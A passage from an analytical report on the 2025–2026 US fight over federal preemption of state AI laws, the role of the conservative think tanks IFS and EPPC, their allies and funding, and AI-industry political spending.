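On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill was not the "best place" for preemption, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. Trump then acted without Congress, and *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes executive action as the centre of that month's technology policy. On 11 December he signed an order that required the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state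 AI laws in court, for example as unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, and California's Democratic attorney general both objected.

The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) explains that an executive order cannot itself invalidate a state statute. An order can still discourage legislators from passing new laws, but this one doesn't seem to have discouraged many. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

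### Utah's HB 286

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the order as a way to block "woke" rules from Democratic states. IFS understood that the administration had promised to leave child-safety laws alone. A few months later, the White House sent Republican legislators in Utah a one-sentence memo against HB 286, calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda.

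HB 286 would have required the companies that build the most advanced models to publish plans for reducing harms to children and the public. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists it among several bills that called for a separate child-protection plan. In IFS's *Utah Poll* (2026), Toscano and Bailey wrote that the White House appeared to have broken its promise. That depends on whether HB 286 counts as a child-safety bill, since it also covered catastrophic risks. But the memo did not distinguish between the two parts, and it did not include any changes that would have made the child-safety part acceptable.

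Toscano and Bailey answered with a December 2025 national poll of 6,200 voters, with extra respondents in six states, including more than 500 in Utah. In Utah, 63% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats supported states' right to regulate AI. About 70% of Utah voters called AI concerning or a big threat, close to the 71% of voters nationwide who took a negative view. Majorities also backed fining AI companies for four of the five kinds of harm the poll described. Support for fines was especially strong for harms to children and catastrophic harms.

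The poll included about 500 people in Utah, so its margin of error is more than four points for the state as a whole and must be much larger for Utah's Democrats. It also didn't ask about HB 286. IFS inferred that the bill would be popular because voters liked its aims, but the poll asked about fines for harm that had occurred, whereas the bill's main requirement was to publish a plan.

Public Opinion Strategies, a polling firm, found that 90% of its sample supported HB 286, according to a footnote in the IFS article. The two results point the same way but differ by more than 20 points. More people probably support a safety bill when it is described to them than support the general principle that states may regulate AI. Support would presumably have been lower if the question had described the cost to companies or a competing federal law.

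The poll's comparison of public figures is less useful. Shown statements without the speakers' names, Utah voters preferred Pope Leo XIV's to the investor Marc Andreessen's by nearly three to one. But the pope asked developers to respect justice and human life, which few people would dispute, while Andreessen called AI quite possibly the best thing civilization has created. Sacks's argument for cutting red tape is closer to the policy dispute, and 30% of Utah voters agreed with it while 29% disagreed.

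### Counting the state laws

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a federal AI law that would override state rules and be "minimally burdensome" to companies. Child-safety advocates complained that it placed the duty of care for children on parents, according to The Daily Signal. Sacks defended it, saying the fifty states were taking fifty different approaches, with 1,200 AI bills introduced that year.

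IFS replied with Hayden's April 2026 survey. He begins by pointing out that most bills fail. In 2025, state legislators introduced 1,136 bills related to AI and enacted 136, or 12%. Only 26 of the 136 directly regulated AI companies. Hayden took these numbers from MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation and introduces its report in *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025).

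He then did his own count of laws enacted from 2023 to 2025. Using lists from MultiState and the National Conference of State Legislatures, he found 276 that dealt with AI, excluding those on self-driving vehicles. Of these, 33 (12%) contained rules specific to AI developers or deployers (the people and organisations that put AI to use), and they came from 12 states. This share of enacted laws is unrelated to the 12% of bills that passed in 2025.

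The rest of the 276 include much that no AI company would mind. States passed 43 laws that put money for AI in their budgets, and 85 on government use of AI or on committees to study it. Another 82 dealt with deepfakes. Only ten laws, in eight states, regulated chatbots. (Some laws appear in more than one category.)

Hayden shows convincingly that the figure of 1,200 bills is misleading. His own count of 33 is harder to check, because he reports 69 consumer-protection laws in 28 states but does not explain which of them he left out of the 33, or why. The number of laws also grew, from 99 in 2024 to 136 in 2025 by MultiState's count.

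A small number of laws can also be a burden if they conflict, or if one large state's rules end up applying to everyone. Hayden replies that the states share the same concerns, and that their laws show a consensus that Americans want safety, transparency and accountability. But states can agree on a concern and still write different rules. In his examples, California requires chatbots to remind users that they are not human, New Hampshire makes companies liable if their chatbots encourage a child to harm himself, and Texas bans chatbots from encouraging crime. A company can obey all three, so this patchwork is fairly mild. Hayden also admits that lobbying shapes which bills become law, which limits how much those laws can show about what voters want.

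In the survey, Hayden calls preemption a normal part of American life with a basis in the Constitution, but objects to its breadth. He thinks earlier proposals would very likely have overridden state social media laws as well. He points to Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act as a better model. It makes clear that states may pass stronger protections for children and consumers, so federal law would in effect set a minimum in those areas. Companies that want a single set of rules would gain little, since they might still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

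### The June 2026 offer

On 10 June, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for passing child-safety bills. The main bill was the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). The Senate's version would give platforms a "duty of care", requiring them to take reasonable steps against harms from features such as endless scroll. The package would also include age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which covers digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn, who was negotiating for the Senate side, promised that there would be no "blanket preemption", according to IAPP's *A View from DC*.

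Speaking for IFS in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), Cochrane said, "What's going to make or break the deal is the language of preemption." He said some people in the White House still wanted the broadest preemption, and that IFS would oppose any bill that would "preempt far more than what you protect". In his view, a federal law should override state laws only where it provides protections of its own.

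Cochrane's test was looser than the condition Hayden had praised two months earlier in Blackburn's draft, which let states go beyond the federal rule on children's safety. Cochrane's would let Congress replace state laws on a subject as long as it put real protections in their place. IFS may have been willing to compromise for KOSA, or Cochrane may have been describing only the minimum.

In early June, the White House briefed EPPC and other groups, including the American Principles Project, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and an anti-rape organisation. Two of the five points officials presented dealt with state AI laws. People familiar with the meeting told Mitchell that these two points went well beyond laws that conflict with the package. They would also have covered all state social media protections, including age verification and parental consent, and state versions of the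 GUARD Act.

That would fail Cochrane's test, because the package did not include the federal GUARD Act at the time. It would also have undone some of EPPC's work on parental-consent laws. Mitchell quotes nobody from EPPC, and attending a briefing does not imply endorsement. A White House official told her that the meeting was preliminary and the administration had no position on the proposals discussed.

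Free-market groups disliked the offer for the opposite reason. In the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026), Josh Withrow and Adam Thierer called it a bad deal that the technology companies should reject. They want relief from state AI laws but consider the online-safety bills unconstitutional. The James Madison Institute, another free-market think tank, warned of a "Pyrrhic victory" in which Americans would lose freedom to speak online. If the bills are unconstitutional, the trade would also be bad for IFS and EPPC, because courts could strike down the federal protections and leave the preemption standing, unless Congress tied the two together in the text.

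Joel Thayer's position in the Daily Signal's *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (2026) is close to Cochrane's. He thinks the only question is how far Congress should preempt state laws, and that broader preemption must come with broader federal protections.

The White House was divided over how much state law to preempt, and the House and Senate were far apart, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). On 29 June the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act. It combined parts of 14 proposals but left out the duty of care, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026). KOSA's Senate sponsors, Blackburn and Blumenthal, rejected it the same day, calling it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS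 Act* (2026).

### Where the fight stands, and how much the institutes mattered

States have kept passing AI laws. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control enacted laws on companion chatbots or something similar in the first half of 2026. This makes it harder to present state regulation as a left-wing project.

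In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress has made no more progress on binding safeguards than on preemption. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

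Democrats won the November midterms and will control both chambers from January. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the new Congress to want stricter regulation than Trump would sign. Each side can therefore block the other's legislation, which leaves AI regulation to the states for now. IFS prefers this to broad preemption, though it leaves children unprotected in states without AI laws.

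It is hard to show that IFS or EPPC changed a vote. The House passed the moratorium despite their opposition. The turning point in the Senate came when Blackburn broke with Cruz, but she was also hearing from Tennessee's music industry, which wanted to protect the state's law against copying artists' voices. IFS published its November poll less than two weeks before Scalise gave up on putting the limits in the defence bill, but he also faced resistance from Democrats and Republican governors.

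The best evidence of their influence is that the White House changed what it offered. In 2025 it backed preemption and offered little in return. A year later it was offering federal child-safety laws and briefing EPPC and its allies on the terms. Democrats would have opposed broad preemption anyway, so the administration needed Republican votes that social conservatives could put at risk. Each institute can probably claim credit only as part of a coalition that could make preemption politically difficult.

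## Who are their allies, and who pays for the work?

IFS and EPPC belong to a small circle of conservative groups that work on technology. In March 2026 IFS joined several of the others in a new coalition, the Alliance for a Better Future (ABF). IFS has also received $550,000 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose main concern is the danger from advanced AI. EPPC does not appear to have joined ABF or received money from FLI.

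### The conservative partners

The Heritage Foundation has mostly contributed people and its name. Its people helped write the 2025 statement *A Future for the Family* and signed it, and Cochrane came to IFS from Heritage. American Principles Project is an advocacy group that also campaigns in elections, and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) campaigns against pornography and sexual abuse. The White House briefed both groups, along with EPPC, on its June 2026 offer, so officials evidently wanted their support.

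Family Policy Alliance connects the circle to state politics, where most AI laws are made. It works with a network of Family Policy Councils, which lobby state legislatures. *Family Policy Alliance Announces Partnership to Protect Kids* (DeRoche, 2026) promised these councils resources, policy frameworks and advocacy tools developed jointly with ABF.

Brad Littlejohn, who has moved from EPPC to American Compass, a conservative think tank focused on economic policy, did much of the organising. In *Fighting for a Better Future*, he says ABF began as a Signal group chat where conservatives coordinated against the moratorium in the summer of 2025. He thinks the field has room for "at least a couple dozen of us", which suggests that few people do this work.

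The group met in early September 2025 to plan for the next attempt at preemption. They chose the slogan "no preemption without protection", which is close to the test Cochrane applied to the White House's offer nine months later, and decided to seek state laws in the meantime, including age limits on harmful AI companions. Littlejohn credits the chat group with a "non-trivial role" in the moratorium's defeat, though as a participant he is not a neutral judge.

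### The Alliance for a Better Future

Alliance for Better Future (ABF) launched on 23 March 2026, three days after the White House published its framework for a federal AI law. Its chairman is Tim Estes, who runs an AI company. Its chief executive is Janet Kelly, who was Virginia's secretary of health and human resources under Governor Glenn Youngkin. In its launch announcement, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), the group said it would spend at least $10 million that year on advocacy in Washington and the states. It did not say where the money would come from.

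Littlejohn chairs ABF's policy council, which has representatives from nine organisations. The announcement named five: IFS, Family Policy Alliance, NCOSE, American Principles Project and Heritage. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* repeated the list. But the Daily Signal corrected *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (Mitchell, 2026) with an editor's note that Heritage is not part of ABF. The correction is probably right, since Heritage founded the Daily Signal.

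None of these accounts names EPPC. It could be one of the organisations ABF didn't name, but there is no good reason to count it as a member. Littlejohn's role doesn't make EPPC a member, because he had already left EPPC.

ABF wants to hold technology companies accountable to families and give parents more control, to favour AI that adds to workers' skills over AI that replaces workers, and to keep American AI under democratic control and out of the hands of foreign adversaries. This agenda is broader than Morell's focus on children and closer to Toscano's mix of family and work.

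The group also released a poll of likely voters, which the firm OnMessage conducted from 5 to 9 March. In the poll, 83% were concerned about the development of AI, and 81% wanted safeguards for consumers and children, while 10% preferred that companies operate without restrictions. Given two candidates, 77% preferred one who supported innovation with safeguards, and 13% preferred one who said the United States could not restrict AI because China would get ahead.

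The second candidate is close to a straw man, since even the White House's framework, which ABF's allies thought too weak, called for some measures to protect children. The dispute is over which safeguards to adopt and whether states may add their own, and these questions don't cover either issue. Other questions invited agreement, and 88% agreed that chatbots should be banned from discussing ways of committing suicide with users, while 86% agreed that billionaires were buying off politicians to keep AI unrestricted. IFS's June 2025 question about the moratorium had gaps, but it was a much fairer test of opinion on a policy that Congress was considering.

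ABF's record since then is confusing. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that a group of that name spent just over $1 million on Mike Rogers's Senate campaign in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins's in Maine and $171,000 on Ashley Hinson's in Iowa. It also bought an ad for Roger Marshall in Kansas. All four Republicans lost. The reported total is about $2 million, at most a fifth of what ABF had planned to spend on advocacy.

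The Kansas ad promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit". *AI and Crypto's Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* (Gil 2026) calls ABF "pro-AI". *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) lists it as an ally of Leading the Future, the industry's best-known super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). But in March, ABF had presented itself as a counterweight to that kind of spending.

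Reporters may have classified the group by its candidates and its ad. The ad doesn't strictly contradict ABF's launch, because a conservative can want rules to protect children and still distrust the rules Sanders would write. ABF may also have decided that it needed grateful Republican senators more than a consistent message. White and Gil do not identify the group's leaders, so they could conceivably have found another organisation with the same name. Nothing they report ties IFS to the ads, and a seat on a policy council doesn't normally bring control over election spending.

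### New Orleans and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The circle's other alliance reaches well beyond the right. In early January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans to discuss AI. They did not know who else was coming until they entered the room, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a press report that the Institute for Family Studies reposted. The guests included church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists, and supporters of both Sanders and Trump.

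FLI published the result on 4 March as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its five guidelines call for AI development to put humanity first, and emphasise preventing a few people from gaining too much power, protecting the well-being of children, families and communities, and preserving human agency and liberty. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's press release, described the backers as a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil-society groups. The signatories included Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the AFL-CIO trade union federation and the Progressive Democrats of America.

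It is unclear whether anyone from IFS or EPPC attended the meeting or signed the declaration. IFS reposted the article, which shows interest but doesn't establish that it took part. Both institutes could agree with the language about children and families, but it is so general that nearly anyone could.

### Do they fear what FLI fears?

FLI and similar groups worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, because people might lose control of it and even die out. Toscano and Morell's case relies little on this danger. Neither argues in their main essays or comments to the White House that AI could wipe out humanity, so it is hard to tell how likely they think that is.

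Toscano also signed the National Declaration on AI and Kids' Safety in May 2025, as did Wilcox. According to InfluenceWatch's *Institute for Family Studies (IFS)*, the signatories complained of sexual content, psychological manipulation and harmful advice to children. They asked for independent safety audits, product liability for AI that endangers minors, and a ban on manipulative design. IFS has come closest to FLI's concerns in defending Utah's HB 286, which also covered catastrophic risks.

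If engineers learned to make AI reliably obedient, much of FLI's fear would ease. Toscano's might grow, since a perfectly patient and well-behaved chatbot would be a stronger rival to a child's family than a faulty one. Morell would still object to a safe product that taught a child to put himself at the centre. Keeping teenagers off AI companions, meanwhile, would do almost nothing to stop a company from building a system it could not control.

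They also differ on the race with China. Morell's support for American leadership in AI, including weapons, is hard to reconcile with any plan to slow the most advanced systems. IFS's own polling also found some enthusiasm for AI. In IFS's *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the most popular favourable statement came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said that faster scientific progress from AI would bring enormous gains in quality of life. Among voters, 38% agreed and 18% disagreed. IFS concluded that Americans like AI as a tool for technical advances but feel no moral duty to advance it.

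So the two sides are allied over means. Both want companies to answer for harm, and both have reason to resist a federal law that blocks state rules without replacing them. The alliance could break if Congress offered strict controls on the most powerful models in exchange for overriding state laws on AI companions. Some AI-safety groups might accept that trade, but the two institutes almost certainly would not.

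### The FLI grant and the institutes' finances

FLI gave the $550,000 for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", which aims to guide AI development so that it protects human and family interests. The page describing the grant, Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026), is dated 17 July 2026, but Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* lists the project among those it funded in 2025. The same list includes a faith-informed AI initiative in Utah, so IFS was not FLI's only way of reaching religious audiences.

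The grant is large for IFS. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, puts IFS's revenue at $1.41 million in 2022 and $1.37 million in 2023. The grant equals about 40% of the 2023 figure and about half of what IFS spent that year. By comparison, the conservative Bradley Foundation gave IFS between $50,000 and $150,000 a year from 2013 to 2024. FLI's share of IFS's annual income would be smaller if IFS has grown since 2023 or if FLI is paying the grant over several years.

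EPPC is several times larger, but it is unclear who pays for its AI work. EPPC is not on FLI's list of 2025 grants, though FLI says the list is incomplete.

### Is conservative opposition to AI manufactured?

Some on the right accuse AI-safety donors of "astroturfing", or faking a grassroots movement, by buying the appearance of conservative support. They mean donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that directs giving by estimated impact and many of whose members worry about extinction from AI. The investor Marc Andreessen has called efforts by AI's critics "doomer astroturf", according to Newstalk ZB's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in midterms*.

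The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* makes the most detailed case against a group called Humans First. It reports that two people who worked at the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group without publicising that they worked there. The center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Humans First then recruited Joe Allen, an associate of Bannon, as a co-founder. The Dossier also criticises FLI, whose leader Max Tegmark invited Allen to New Orleans.

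The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* cites a claim by the Bull Moose Project, an America First group, that the effective altruism movement spent $5.9 billion in six years and hired Republican lobbyists for "cover". The total includes left-of-centre causes and grantmaking in general, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI, let alone on conservatives.

The Dossier names neither IFS nor EPPC, and Andreessen aimed his remark at AI's critics in general. But IFS is open to the charge in a way that EPPC is not, because IFS took FLI's money.

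Both institutes were already campaigning on technology in August 2022, about three years before the grant, and this is the best answer to the criticism. Their argument about AI companions is recognisably the same one they had made about phones. The Dossier accepts that Beck's and Bannon's scepticism may be genuine and argues that organisers "harvested" views they had not created. If so, the money amplified real opinions, as most political donations do.

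Public unease about AI also looks real. Gage reports that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. But many of those voters were probably thinking about electricity bills rather than chatbots.

A grant can change what an institute works on without changing what it believes. IFS's December 2025 poll and its defence of HB 286 came in or after the year of the grant. IFS might have done both anyway, since the bill also dealt with child safety, but nobody outside the two organisations can easily tell. FLI published the grant and its amount, so readers can consider it when judging IFS's work.

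### The money on the other side

IFS's grant is far smaller than what AI companies and their investors spend on politics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI developers and a few executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. Leading the Future is the main political group for donors who want lighter regulation. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to Gage.

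Leading the Future wants one national framework for AI. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, told CNBC that the group does not oppose state laws as such and pointed to its support for an AI law in New York.

Industry money also funds the other side. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gave $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that wants binding rules for the most advanced AI. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* that the group started the project in July 2026 to win Republicans over to AI safeguards. The astroturfing charge is stronger against Public First Action than against IFS, because an AI company is funding a group that sets out to change conservative opinion. Public First Action also shields its donors, a practice that Transformer criticised in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's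 funding them*, whereas Leading the Future discloses all of its donors. None of these accounts reports that Public First Action has paid IFS, EPPC or ABF.

ABF's description of the dispute as families against technology companies is therefore too simple. By Gage's figures, groups favouring lighter regulation spent $27.9 million on the 2026 elections, and groups favouring stricter rules spent $44.4 million. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, but it has more than $20 million left and says it is preparing for 2028.
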